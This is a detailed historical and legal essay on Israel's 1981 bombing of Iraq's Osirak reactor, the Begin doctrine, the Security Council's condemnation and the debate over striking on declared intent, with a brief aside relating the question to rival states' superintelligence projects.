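# Osirak 1981 and the Begin Doctrine as a Precedent for Striking on Declared Intent

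## The reactor, the raid and the doctrine

Osirak was a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq meant to make atomic bombs there for use against Israel, and his government announced it would not let any enemy develop such weapons. Officials and historians call that policy the Begin doctrine. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Scholars still disagree over whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or gave Iraq a reason to build one in secret.

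Begin's government justified the raid partly by declared intent, meaning what a leader says in public about his aims, as distinct from what he privately wants or is able to do. It cited a remark by Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, but nobody has found that remark in the newspaper Begin named. Readers need some physics, some law and the order of events to follow the argument over the remark and the raid.

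### Weapons material, inspections and striking first

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, and a state can get it in two ways. The first is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain such a reaction, and a weapon needs around 90 percent. Engineers can raise that share without a reactor, using centrifuges or other machines that sort atoms by their slight differences in weight. The second way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Operators put ordinary uranium in or around the core, where some of the atoms absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium. They then remove the uranium, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Irradiated uranium is highly radioactive, so technicians handle it by remote control in a shielded laboratory called a hot cell.

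Bombing a reactor therefore blocks the plutonium route but leaves enrichment open. Osirak was also to run on uranium that was already 93 percent uranium-235, so a government willing to give up the reactor could in principle have used the fuel itself for a bomb.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one before 1967. In return, it offers members access to civilian nuclear technology. Iraq had joined, but Israel and France had not. French leaders did assure Israel's foreign minister in April 1975 that France would behave as if it had signed, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005), a study by an American fighter pilot who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers about the raid.

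NPT members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they count in the fuel store, the reactor and the spent fuel pond. They can report a discrepancy but cannot stop a diversion, and no inspection can establish what a government will want in five years. A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice.

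The remaining distinction, between pre-emptive and preventive strikes, is one of timing. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an assault that the striking state believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Lawyers who accept a right of "anticipatory self-defense" usually confine it to pre-emption. Under the test Ford gives, the danger must be instant and overwhelming and leave "no moment for deliberation." The Security Council did not condemn Israel for attacking Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Time's *Attack* cited that precedent alongside Begin's argument for bombing Osirak.

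By these definitions the Osirak raid was preventive. The reactor had not started up, Iraq had no bomb, and Israeli ministers had deliberated for years. People at the time used the words loosely. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, warned Washington of "preemptive strikes" in July 1980 and of "preventive moves" that December, both times meaning the same possible bombing. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, was stricter. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981) she refused to accept that the attack was "an essential pre-emptive act of self-defence." The choice of word matters because a government that strikes years ahead cannot point to troops massing at a border, as one that pre-empts can. It has to argue from what its rival is building and has said.

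### From the purchase to the first air attack

Iraq had a small Soviet-built reactor and in the mid-1970s sought a larger one. Saddam Hussein, then the regime's second-in-command, approached Jacques Chirac, the French prime minister. According to Ford, Saddam pressed for a gas-graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium. France did not supply that reactor, and in 1976 Iraq bought an Osiris-class research reactor, which produces neutrons for experiments and generates no electricity. The sale included a second, smaller reactor, a limited supply of enriched uranium and technical training. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified records, set out these terms in a briefing that Shafaq News (2021) reprinted. French engineers named the main reactor Osirak, from "Osiris" and "Iraq". The Iraqis called it Tammuz 1, after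 the month in which the Ba'ath party had taken power. Construction began in 1979.

Italy provided laboratories and training, and the Italian firm SNIA Techint made the hot cells. Other laboratories use hot cells to examine reactor fuel and prepare medical isotopes, so Ford's claim that Iraqi technicians could have used them only to extract bomb material is too strong. Still, the equipment made American officials uneasy. The Carter administration thought Italy had gone far in providing technology that could help Iraq produce plutonium, and by the end of 1980 US intelligence believed that some plutonium might already have reached Iraq from Italy.

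Israel tried persuasion first. In 1977 and 1978 its ambassador in Paris asked France to substitute a less enriched fuel called Caramel, and the French answered that Caramel was untested and not what Iraq had ordered. In September 1980 another Israeli ambassador asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to intercede with Paris. Schmidt considered the request but declined, saying that France's promises would have to be enough.

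On 6 April 1979 saboteurs blew up Osirak's core structures in storage at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, shortly before shipment. An organization calling itself the "French Ecological Group" claimed the attack, and the French authorities never caught any of its members. On 13 June 1980 (some accounts give the 14th) Yahya al-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist working for Iraq, was murdered in his Paris hotel room. He had come to France to oversee the first delivery of nuclear material. The only witness, Marie-Claude Magal, was killed less than a month later. Three bombs went off at SNIA Techint on 7 August, and that summer scientists and technicians connected with the project received threatening letters signed by a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution."

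Suspicion immediately fell on Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Ford lists the incidents as possible Israeli work and adds that the French authorities were not convinced that Mossad had a part in the murder. The Archive's researchers, in the briefing that Shafaq News carried, state flatly that Israel carried out both the 1979 sabotage and the murder. This is now the common view, though the briefing gives no evidence for it.

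Begin also warned the United States in advance. On 17 July 1980 he called Lewis to his home and asked him to send President Carter a personal appeal to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Lewis then cabled Washington that Israel would probably feel compelled to act alone within about six months, well before Iraq had a weapon. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, Lewis also alerted the incoming Reagan team to the danger, but its members lost or ignored his reports and were surprised by the raid.

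Iran bombed the site first. At dawn on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, four Iranian F-4 Phantoms crossed the border and let Iraqi radar detect them. Two then dropped to low altitude and turned for Tuwaitha. The CIA reported the next day that "only secondary buildings were hit," and one Iranian pilot complained that his side might as well have dropped a sack of rocks. The raid had a larger effect on the workforce, as about 400 French scientists, technicians and engineers left Iraq. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, also reports that an Iranian jet photographed the reactor on 30 November and that the pictures went to Israel in a metal briefcase. That account comes from a magazine article that named no sources, so it deserves much less weight than the CIA report.

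Iran's attack had a second consequence, a verbal one. The remark that Israel later attributed to Saddam was supposedly his response to it.

### The raid

Begin's cabinet approved an attack in principle in October 1980, by ten votes to six. The air force had been working on one since 1977, when the defense minister, Ezer Weizman, asked for a plan to bomb a target more than 650 nautical miles away. Planners also considered a commando raid but dropped it because it would involve well over 200 people, require heavy transport across open desert, and probably kill Iraqi guards and foreign scientists. New American F-16s gave the air force the range it needed. The planners chose unguided bombs because cloud over the target could stop guided ones from working. The pilots practiced for more than nine months, using a radar dome in the Negev desert as a stand-in for the reactor.

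On Sunday, 7 June 1981, eight F-16s, each carrying two 2,000-pound bombs, took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai with six F-15s to protect them. They crossed the Gulf of Aqaba, passing directly over King Hussein of Jordan's yacht, and flew through Saudi airspace into Iraq. The flight in lasted an hour and thirty-three minutes, at about 100 feet above the desert and 360 knots. Near the target, the F-15s climbed to watch for Iraqi fighters and jam Iraqi radar. The F-16s also had to climb to avoid the blast from their own bombs, which would reach some 2,800 feet into the air, and the climb briefly exposed them to ground fire. The bombing took less than two minutes.

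Accounts of the flight differ in places. *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981), a report for the news agency UPI a week after the raid, cites American sources and states that the pilots refueled in the air and posed as Jordanians by speaking Arabic. Ford writes that the formation kept radio silence and flew aircraft that could make the trip without refueling. His version is more likely on fuel, since the long practice flights he describes were exercises in making fuel last.

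Kroeger also found an eyewitness, Jacques Rimbaud, a French technician with the day off who watched from a café terrace three minutes' run from the site. He called the precision of the bombing "stupefying" and thought anyone who wanted to rebuild would first have to demolish what was left. American satellite images later confirmed that 14 of the 16 bombs had landed within 30 feet of the center of the reactor. The dome had caved in. Every Israeli aircraft returned. The pilots left the smaller reactor nearby standing, which may be why the Archive's researchers write that Israel "partially destroyed" the facility, while *Operation Opera*, from Israel's Ministry of Defense, records complete destruction.

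The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, an engineer. Israel had picked a Sunday because it expected the foreign staff to be away, and it wrongly reported in its first announcement that no foreign experts had been harmed.

### The announcement of 8 June

Begin telephoned Lewis that evening with the news. The government announced the raid the next day in a statement that explained it and ended with a general rule. "Under no circumstances," it said, "will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people." It added that it would defend Israel's citizens "in time," with every means it had.

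Israel announced the raid on 8 June 1981, although the Jewish Virtual Library's copy of the announcement, *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), is dated 9 June. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), Ambassador Yehuda Blum reproduced the same text for the Council's president and introduced it as an announcement made "today, 8 June 1981." A JTA news report from that day, *Israeli Planes Destroy Iraq Nuclear Reactor Furore Spreads*, gives the time of the announcement as 4 p.m., during the Shavuot holiday. The later date may come from Begin's press conference on 9 June, where he repeated the pledge in slightly different words.

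The rule covers weapons of mass destruction in general, names no country, and applies once an enemy begins to develop such weapons. Ford paraphrases it more narrowly, as a ban on any neighboring state at war with Israel building a reactor that threatens Israel's survival. That fits Osirak closely, but the government's wording would also cover a chemical weapons plant or a hall of centrifuges. Begin had given his cabinet similar guidance as early as late 1977, so the announcement made public a policy he already held. In a CBS interview a few days after the press conference, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, he called the attack "a precedent for every future government in Israel."

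To apply a rule about enemies, a government has to judge whom a weapon is meant for. The statement relied on a remark it attributed to "the ruler of Iraq", that the reactor was meant for Israel alone. Blum's text attributes the remark to Saddam, while JTA's reporter attributed it to Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who had left the presidency in 1979. Because the reactor was not yet running and no bomb existed, much of the argument rested on a claim about intentions. This raises the question of when, if ever, a rival's words justify force against something the rival has not yet built.

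People now ask this about AI because leading companies openly say they aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and some strategists think a rival state's success would threaten their own country's survival. A few have proposed that governments threaten to sabotage such a project, or even bomb its data centers, before it succeeds.

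## Israel's case for striking

Saddam's supposed remark was one part of a longer argument. In June 1981 Begin, his ministers and his diplomats gave five reasons for destroying Osirak. In close to their own words, they were these:

1. Iraq was an enemy that had announced its target. Saddam had stressed that Iraq was building the reactor "against Israel alone," according to the statement of 8 June, which the Jewish Virtual Library reprints. Three days later the Foreign Ministry added, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* (1981), that Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused even a cease-fire.
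2. The reactor could produce bombs, either from enriched uranium or from plutonium. Begin told reporters, as Time records, that Iraq could soon start making three to five of them, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.
3. Israel could not rely on inspections, because Iraq could reach a weapon in secret despite IAEA safeguards.
4. Diplomacy had failed. France and Italy went on helping Iraq in return for oil, and Israel had used up its appeals to them and to the United States.
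5. The reactor would start up at the beginning of July or of September 1981. Once it was running, or "hot," bombing it would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and no Israeli government could contemplate that.

Begin concluded that Israel faced "a terrible dilemma." It could wait and lose its last chance to destroy the reactor without mass casualties, or it could act at once. He called the raid an act of national self-defense, a legal claim that the Security Council rejected.

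Experts disagreed widely over how much plutonium Osirak could have made, and also over inspections. Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector for the Middle East, argued Israel's side of the inspections dispute in Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings, published as *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). He said inspectors could track the French fuel very well but had no access to the Italian hot cells, and could miss ordinary uranium that Iraq put into the reactor and removed between visits. The State Department replied that such a scheme would mean moving hundreds of highly radioactive fuel elements, which cameras could record, and that safeguards would cover the hot cells as soon as nuclear material entered them.

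### The fallout deadline

Begin's last reason combined a start-up date with a prediction about radiation. American officials largely accepted the date. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a secret cable sent two days after the raid, Lewis (1981) told Secretary of State Alexander Haig that, as he understood it, Washington shared Israel's assessment that Osirak would be ready to run as soon as the remaining fuel arrived and engineers installed it. But Mordechai Gur, a former Israeli chief of staff who spoke for the opposition Labor Party on the raid, said he had information that the reactor was not so close to completion.

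The prediction about radiation was much weaker. In its statement of 8 June, Israel said that radiation would have hurt tens of thousands of Baghdad's residents. A day later Begin spoke of hundreds of thousands.

Warren Donnelly, a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, checked the claim that month in a note that the senators printed with their hearings. He assumed a worst case in which a bomb hit the core directly and vaporized all of it while the wind blew toward Baghdad. Shortly before refueling, the core would hold about 2.4 kilograms of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. If half of that rose into the cloud and half of the cloud's contents fell evenly on the city, 600 grams would settle over 78 million square meters, or about 8 micrograms per square meter. To estimate the dose, Donnelly treated the fission products as if they were radium, which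 gave an exposure of about 8 microroentgens an hour. At that rate, a resident would need more than 60 million hours, or some 7,000 years, to receive 500 roentgens, the dose that kills about half the people exposed to it.

That figure greatly understates the danger. Donnelly himself called the comparison with radium a substantial simplification, and fission products fresh from a running core are thousands of times more radioactive, gram for gram, than radium. His conclusion that lethal exposure in Baghdad was "most unlikely" therefore has to depend on his worst case being improbable, a claim with better support. Conventional explosives could hardly vaporize 744 metal fuel plates or lift the vapor high enough to drift over a city, so most of the debris would have landed near the reactor. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 supports his conclusion. A far more powerful reactor burned in the open air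 for days, and the people who died of acute radiation sickness were plant staff and emergency workers, not residents of the town three kilometers away.

Bombing a running reactor would still have done harm. Robert Selden, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the senators that it would certainly contaminate the immediate area, and Donnelly did not rule out cancers years later among people who swallowed small amounts of fallout. Begin therefore had good reason to prefer bombing the reactor before start-up, but much less reason to think Israel could do nothing afterward. The deadline was partly self-imposed, since he said he would never have proposed bombing a hot, or running, reactor. Lewis had no doubt that Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, and Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, had spent months stressing the danger of fallout to Begin as a reason to act soon.

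Start-up would not have given Iraq a bomb either. According to Lewis, Begin feared that Iraq would have a weapons capability within one to three years. The deadline therefore marked the last chance to strike without releasing radiation, well before Iraq was expected to have that capability. Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s in 1981 and later headed Israeli military intelligence, sees this as a general problem with reactors. In *The Begin Doctrine*, published in 2018 by INSS, a Tel Aviv research institute, he writes that an early strike is feasible but has little legitimacy, and that by the time a strike would be legitimate, the reactor is too radioactive to bomb.

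### Whether diplomacy had failed

Israel tried diplomacy before it struck. Ford lists about a dozen Israeli approaches to French officials between 1975 and early 1981, and the answers barely changed. In January 1979 the French premier, Raymond Barre, assured Israel's foreign minister that Saddam had given up the idea of destroying Israel. In July 1980 the French ambassador argued that acquiring a bomb would be "lunacy" for Iraq, because Jews and Arabs lived side by side in Israel and a bomb would kill thousands of Arabs too. When Shimon Peres, the Labor leader, raised the matter with President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing in January 1981, Giscard advised Israel to seek a military pact with the United States.

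The United States was also worried about the suppliers. In July 1979 American diplomats told Italy they strongly believed that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, as the historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz recount in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Begin appealed personally to Carter in July 1980, but the reply five weeks later did not reassure him. "Israel does not intend to rely on promises," he told Lewis. On 17 December Lewis briefed him again, saying that the United States was pressing France and Italy and that a hasty attack would badly set back the prospects for peace in the region. Lewis asked his superiors for permission to update Begin every two or three months, but the conversation lapsed, and he thought the silence might have contributed to the decision to strike.

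According to Ford, Haig told Begin in April 1981 that the American effort had failed. That is hard to reconcile with Lewis's cable two months later, in which he felt he had to explain the whole history to Haig. Some American officials accepted Israel's complaint. Douglas Feith, then on the White House staff, blamed Carter for the crisis in a memo quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021), and urged Reagan not to criticize Begin.

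The State Department disagreed. Walter Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told the senators on 18 June that Israel "had not exhausted all the diplomatic options available," though he also admitted serious misgivings about where Iraq's program was heading. His opening statement named no remaining option, but other records suggest two. One was to give François Mitterrand time to restrict French nuclear exports. Mitterrand had defeated Giscard on 10 May, and Peres reportedly wrote to Begin that day that Mitterrand had agreed to the restrictions and deserved a chance to impose them. The other was for France to withhold fuel. Osirak could not start without further deliveries, and the State Department pointed out that running it hard enough to make large amounts of plutonium would take several fresh cores a year.

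France had also kept secret an agreement with Iraq that provided for French oversight of the reactor. The senators learned of it during their hearings. Senator Paul Sarbanes found it "absolutely incredible" that anyone should now cite the agreement as a protection, since neither Israel nor the IAEA could have taken account of it without knowing it existed. He was right that Israel could not fairly have been expected to weigh it, but France could have disclosed the agreement under pressure.

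The claim that diplomacy had failed was true of Giscard's government but premature for Mitterrand's, which had been in office for 17 days when Israel struck. How long Israel could wait for Mitterrand depended on whether the risk of fallout ruled out any attack after the reactor's start-up in July. He had only weeks to act if it did, but longer if attacking a running reactor was merely worse than attacking a cold one.

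### The argument without Saddam's remark

Saddam's remark is unconfirmed, but several parts of Israel's case do not depend on it: Iraqi leaders' open refusal to accept Israel's existence, the reactor's capacity, the doubts about inspections and the start-up dates. The remark matters because it would link Iraq's enmity to this particular reactor. Without such a declaration, Begin had to infer Osirak's purpose from what Iraq had bought or appeal to secret intelligence.

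Begin did later cite intelligence. In a December 1981 message to Lewis, printed in JTA's *Text of Begin's Statement* (1981), he said there was "final information" that the reactor was going to produce a bomb, but declined to say who had supplied it. Lewis had given him a more cautious American assessment in the December 1980 briefing, saying that Washington had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build weapons, but that the program exceeded the country's apparent needs and seemed meant to give it the option.

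Begin thought it was enough that Iraq would have the option of using a bomb. Time summarized his view as being that no government in Israel's position could gamble that an enemy with atomic bombs would not use them. Others in his circle had reasons that depended even less on what Saddam might do. Moshe Nissim, the justice minister, thought that both superpowers would court a nuclear-armed Iraq, which would have hurt Israel even if Iraq never used the bomb. Eitan wrote privately to South Africa's defense minister that June that Israel would not allow "these crazy Arabs to possess nuclear weapons." In the letter, which the Wilson Center has published, he dismissed any suggestion that Osirak was only for research.

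The argument therefore stands without the remark, but it becomes much broader and harder for outsiders to check. It then covers any hostile state with a suitable reactor, rather than one ruler who had named his victim, and other governments must take the evidence of the reactor's purpose on trust. Israel's enemies could use the same reasoning against Israel, which was at war with Iraq and kept inspectors out of its own reactor at Dimona. The CIA had concluded in 1974 that Israel already had nuclear weapons. *Israel's raid as a warning symptom*, an opinion article published in the Christian Science Monitor at the time, made this objection while accepting for the sake of argument what Israel said about Iraq's intentions. It warned that Iraq might now attack Dimona and that India might attack Pakistan.

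### Opposition in Israel and the election

Many Israeli officials opposed the raid. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*, about half of the participants in the cabinet's deliberations argued against it. Time names three ministers, Yigael Yadin, Yosef Burg and Zevulun Hammer, who feared it would damage relations with the United States. Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir, the foreign minister, supported Begin. The ministers had an intelligence report that Iraq might begin making two or three small weapons within a year. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* also lists as opponents the heads of Mossad and military intelligence and Ezer Weizman, who had asked for the first attack plan in 1977. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) quotes Sharon as later calling the decision perhaps the most difficult any Israeli government had faced.

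After the October vote, Begin took personal control of the operation. Kroeger reported that most ministers learned the aircraft were already in the air only when Begin summoned them to his house on the afternoon of 7 June.

In a partly coded letter of 10 May, Peres urged Begin not to order the strike and warned that it would isolate Israel and expose it to similar attacks. Begin made the letter public after the raid, during the campaign for the 30 June election. Peres protested that he had objected only to the date then planned, the day of the French presidential vote. According to JTA's account at the time, the text supports Begin's reading better, since the risks of isolation and retaliation applied to a strike on any date. But the letter also suggested that policy might change under Mitterrand, so Peres may have objected to both the timing and the strike itself.

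Labor accused the government of timing the raid to win votes. Gur said Begin could have waited until after the election, because even a defeated cabinet would have stayed in office for several months. He also complained of a "hysterical use of the threat of a holocaust." But he insisted that using American aircraft for the raid was within Israel's right of self-defense, and he objected mainly to the timing and Begin's manner.

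Ford agrees with Labor that domestic politics was the main reason for the timing, and he says Begin was behind in the polls in May. But a pre-raid poll cited by Time had Begin's Likud party ahead by 38 percent to 33, after trailing by 44 to 14 in January. If that poll was right, Begin was winning and had more to lose from a failed mission than to gain from a successful one. The planned dates are also evidence against a pure election stunt. The government first scheduled the strike for November 1980 but called it off because of the Iran-Iraq war. Military papers described in The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021) show that commanders then settled on 31 May and postponed the strike by a week to avoid Begin's summit with President Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

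Lewis thought that electoral considerations were "not totally absent" but gave more weight to a wish to warn Syria, which had moved missiles into Lebanon. Ford suggests that the vote may also have mattered as a second deadline, because Begin believed that Peres would not order the strike if Labor won. The campaign may explain the announcement better than it explains the attack. Yadlin writes that Israel had decided not to claim responsibility, and that Begin apparently claimed it because of the coming vote. Time instead explains the announcement as a response to Amman Radio, which had already broadcast its own version.

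### From one raid to a doctrine

At his press conference Begin promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. When a reporter asked whether Libya might be next, Begin answered, "Let us deal first with that meshuggener, Saddam Hussein," using the Yiddish for lunatic, and said he would deal with "the other meshuggener," Muammar Gaddafi, another time. He told CBS that the raid set a precedent for future Israeli governments, and added that Israel would not hesitate to stage similar raids on other nuclear plants in the Middle East, according to the political blog Crooks and Liars.

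A later government acted on the precedent in Syria. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert first asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. Bush refused, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007. President Bashar al-Assad had not announced a bomb or a target, but most of Begin's other reasons for striking Osirak also applied. Syria was an enemy, the reactor was not yet running, and inspectors could not monitor it because Assad had hidden it from the IAEA.

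Yadlin, who was head of military intelligence at the time, reports that foreign governments were supportive. He gives several reasons, including that Syria had concealed the project, that Israel informed its main allies, and that Israel did not claim the attack, so Assad could deny it and did not have to retaliate. Syria's concealment served as evidence of intent, as Saddam's remark had been meant to in 1981. It was better evidence because it was something Syria had done rather than a quoted remark.

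Yadlin still includes declarations in his definition of the doctrine, which covers hostile countries that "call for [Israel's] destruction." The government's 1981 wording required only that an enemy be developing weapons of mass destruction, which fits the Syrian case more easily. In 2018 Yadlin also doubted that the doctrine would stay workable, because engineers can disperse, hide and protect centrifuges in ways that are not possible with a reactor. Israel has applied the doctrine to such a program in its strikes on Iran since 2025.

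American opinion of the Osirak raid softened with time, and in a few cases within days. On 19 June 1981, Senator Larry Pressler told his colleagues that he had come to the hearings somewhat critical of the raid but now believed Israel had probably done the only thing a country could do. According to the Wilson Center, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney praised the operation as "outstanding" a decade later, after the Gulf War, and said it had made the American task in Iraq much easier. In a 2005 interview, Bill Clinton said that in retrospect the raid was a really good thing and had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power.

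Cheney and Clinton judged the raid by what they believed it had prevented. Begin's five reasons all concerned the danger of leaving Osirak alone, so they did not address what destroying it would prevent. His only prediction about what Iraq would do after losing the reactor was that rebuilding would take "many years."

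## The Security Council's case against the strike

On 19 June 1981, twelve days after the raid, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to condemn it in *Resolution 487* (1981). Iraq had brought the complaint, and more than 50 speakers had addressed the Council over nine meetings. The resolution is about a page long, and several governments that voted for it wanted something stronger.

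### The seven paragraphs

In the first paragraph the Council "strongly condemns" the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and the norms of international conduct. The drafters copied the relevant rule, Article 2(4), into the preamble. It bars UN members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence.

The resolution's second paragraph calls on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof." The words "threats thereof" also cover Begin's promise to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it. A government can therefore breach Article 2(4) by announcing a policy of future raids, even if it never carries one out.

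The Council's third point was that the raid seriously threatened the whole IAEA safeguards system. The record of the final session, the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), shows that Sigvard Eklund, the agency's director general, had argued this before the vote. In January, his inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material at Tuwaitha. Eklund said that a government outside the NPT had "evidently not felt assured by our findings," and concluded that it had attacked the safeguards system along with the reactor. A state accepts inspectors partly to reassure its neighbors, and it has less reason to do so if a neighbor may bomb the inspected site anyway.

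Fourth, the Council recognized the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states, especially developing countries, to nuclear programs for peaceful purposes. For many delegates this was the main issue. Niger's representative thought Israel was challenging the right of any state in the region to choose its own installations. Porfirio Muñoz Ledo of Mexico, who presided, objected to Israel's argument that a country with so much oil did not need nuclear energy, and compared it to the old caricature of the banana republic. The Council added that the right must be consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not explain how to apply that condition to a research reactor that might also enable its owner to build a bomb.

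In the fifth paragraph, the Council called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards." Blum, the Israeli ambassador, answered that some of the Council's own members, including permanent ones, did not observe the NPT either. That was true of France and China. In the sixth paragraph, the Council considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress," but it did not set a sum or a deadline, or name anyone to assess the claim. Finally, it asked the secretary-general to keep it informed.

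Resolution 487 does not use the word "aggression," although Spain, Uganda, Mexico and others had used it in the debate. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council can impose Chapter VII sanctions once it finds an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace. The resolution refers instead to a "danger to international peace and security," which is not one of those findings.

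### Iraq's treaty record and Saddam's words

The preamble notes that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had testified that the safeguards had worked satisfactorily. It also notes that Israel had not joined the treaty. The Council did not mention Saddam's remarks, Iraq's refusal to make peace with Israel, or what Iraq wanted the reactor for.

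On 16 June the Iraqi delegate, Ismat Kittani, read the Council a report from the Israeli newspaper Davar about the remark that Begin had attributed to Saddam. According to the report, Israel's Foreign Ministry had told its diplomats to stop using the quotation because nobody could find a basis for it (UN Security Council, *2284th Meeting*, 1981). In his main speech three days later, Blum relied on Iraqi leaders' repeated calls for Israel's "liquidation" and on a list of questions about Iraq's nuclear purchases.

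Some delegates objected in principle to judging a state by its presumed aims. Jacques Leprette of France asked where the world would end up if a state could proclaim itself "judge of the intentions of another State" that was following the rules, according to the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981). The Philippine delegate argued that the attack would have been unlawful even if Osirak had been meant for bombs and was about to start up, because otherwise any state could attack another "on mere suspicion of bellicose intent."

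The Philippine argument is stronger than the preamble because it does not require Iraq to have been innocent. Blum quoted an official in Vienna, from that day's New York Times, who thought many people at the IAEA believed Iraq probably intended to make nuclear weapons one day. If the Council's case had depended on Iraq's good faith, later proof of bad faith would have defeated it. The condemnation in the resolution's first paragraph does not depend on Iraq's good faith, though the passages on safeguards and redress rely on it more heavily.

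Blum also complained that the Council was one-sided, and he had a point. Article 2(4) forbids threats by any member, yet he could recall no occasion in 30 years when the UN had called Iraq to account for its threats against Israel. In August 1980 Iraqi officials told American officials that Iraq had been in a state of war with Israel since 1948, according to *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, a memo to President Reagan (Feith and Allen, 1981). The Council told Israel to stop making threats but did not address Iraq's. Under the Charter, though, a state that faces a threat should bring it to the Council, and Israel had not done so. It could have expected little from trying, because the Soviet Union held a veto.

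### Self-defense and imminence

Israel relied on the exception in Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves every member's "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," until the Council has acted. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much the armed-attack condition restricts that right.

Spain, Uganda and Mexico read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and held that a state may defend itself only after an attack has happened. Olara Otunnu of Uganda could recall no case in which the Council had accepted a plea of self-defense when no attack had occurred. Muñoz Ledo of Mexico argued that the Charter had abolished preventive war because powerful states had been able to use the idea to decide for themselves what counted as a threat.

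Other lawyers stress the word "inherent" and argue that the Charter kept an older customary right to forestall an attack that is about to begin. They usually cite the Caroline affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the Caroline, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. In the dispute that followed, Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote the test for pre-emption that Ford quotes, which requires that the danger leave no time to deliberate. Otunnu argued that Israel failed this test too, since Begin and the air force commander had both described months of planning and rehearsal.

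Blum replied that it was absurd to apply the Caroline rule, which dated from the 1830s, to a state facing nuclear destruction. His best-known authority was Sir Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice. Waldock had written that it would be "a travesty of the purposes of the Charter" to make a defending state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. After the vote another Iraqi delegate, Riyadh al-Qaysi, read out the whole passage. In it Waldock named "the strict doctrine of the Caroline" and set conditions that Blum had left out. A state must first take a grave danger to the UN, the UN's action must prove obstructed, delayed or inadequate, and the attack must be "manifestly imminent."

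Read in full, the passage weakens Israel's case, but it also contradicts Spain and Uganda, because Waldock accepted force before the first blow. Blum's other authorities gave him less support than he needed. Stephen Schwebel, a judge on the same court, had argued against ruling out anticipatory self-defense "whatever the circumstances," which leaves open what circumstances would justify it. The Yale law professor Myres McDougal had warned against making states wait like "sitting ducks," but he was writing in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the missiles already existed.

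William Thomas Mallison, a law professor at George Washington University, gave the fullest argument against the raid in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that month. He accepted anticipatory self-defense as an exceptional right but thought Webster's formula was badly worded, since a government has to deliberate to choose lawful means. He proposed three conditions instead: the state must first use any available peaceful procedures, the need to act must be real, and the force must be proportionate to the danger.

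Besides the Caroline, Mallison cited two later precedents. After France's armistice with Germany in June 1940, French warships took refuge at Alexandria, Oran and Martinique, and Britain feared that Germany would use them in an invasion. It offered their commanders a choice of joining the Royal Navy, disarming or facing attack. The ships at Alexandria and Martinique disarmed, but those at Oran refused, and the British sank or badly damaged them. In October 1962 President Kennedy had photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba and advice to bomb them, but he chose a limited naval blockade, which left time for diplomacy. The Organization of American States endorsed it the next day.

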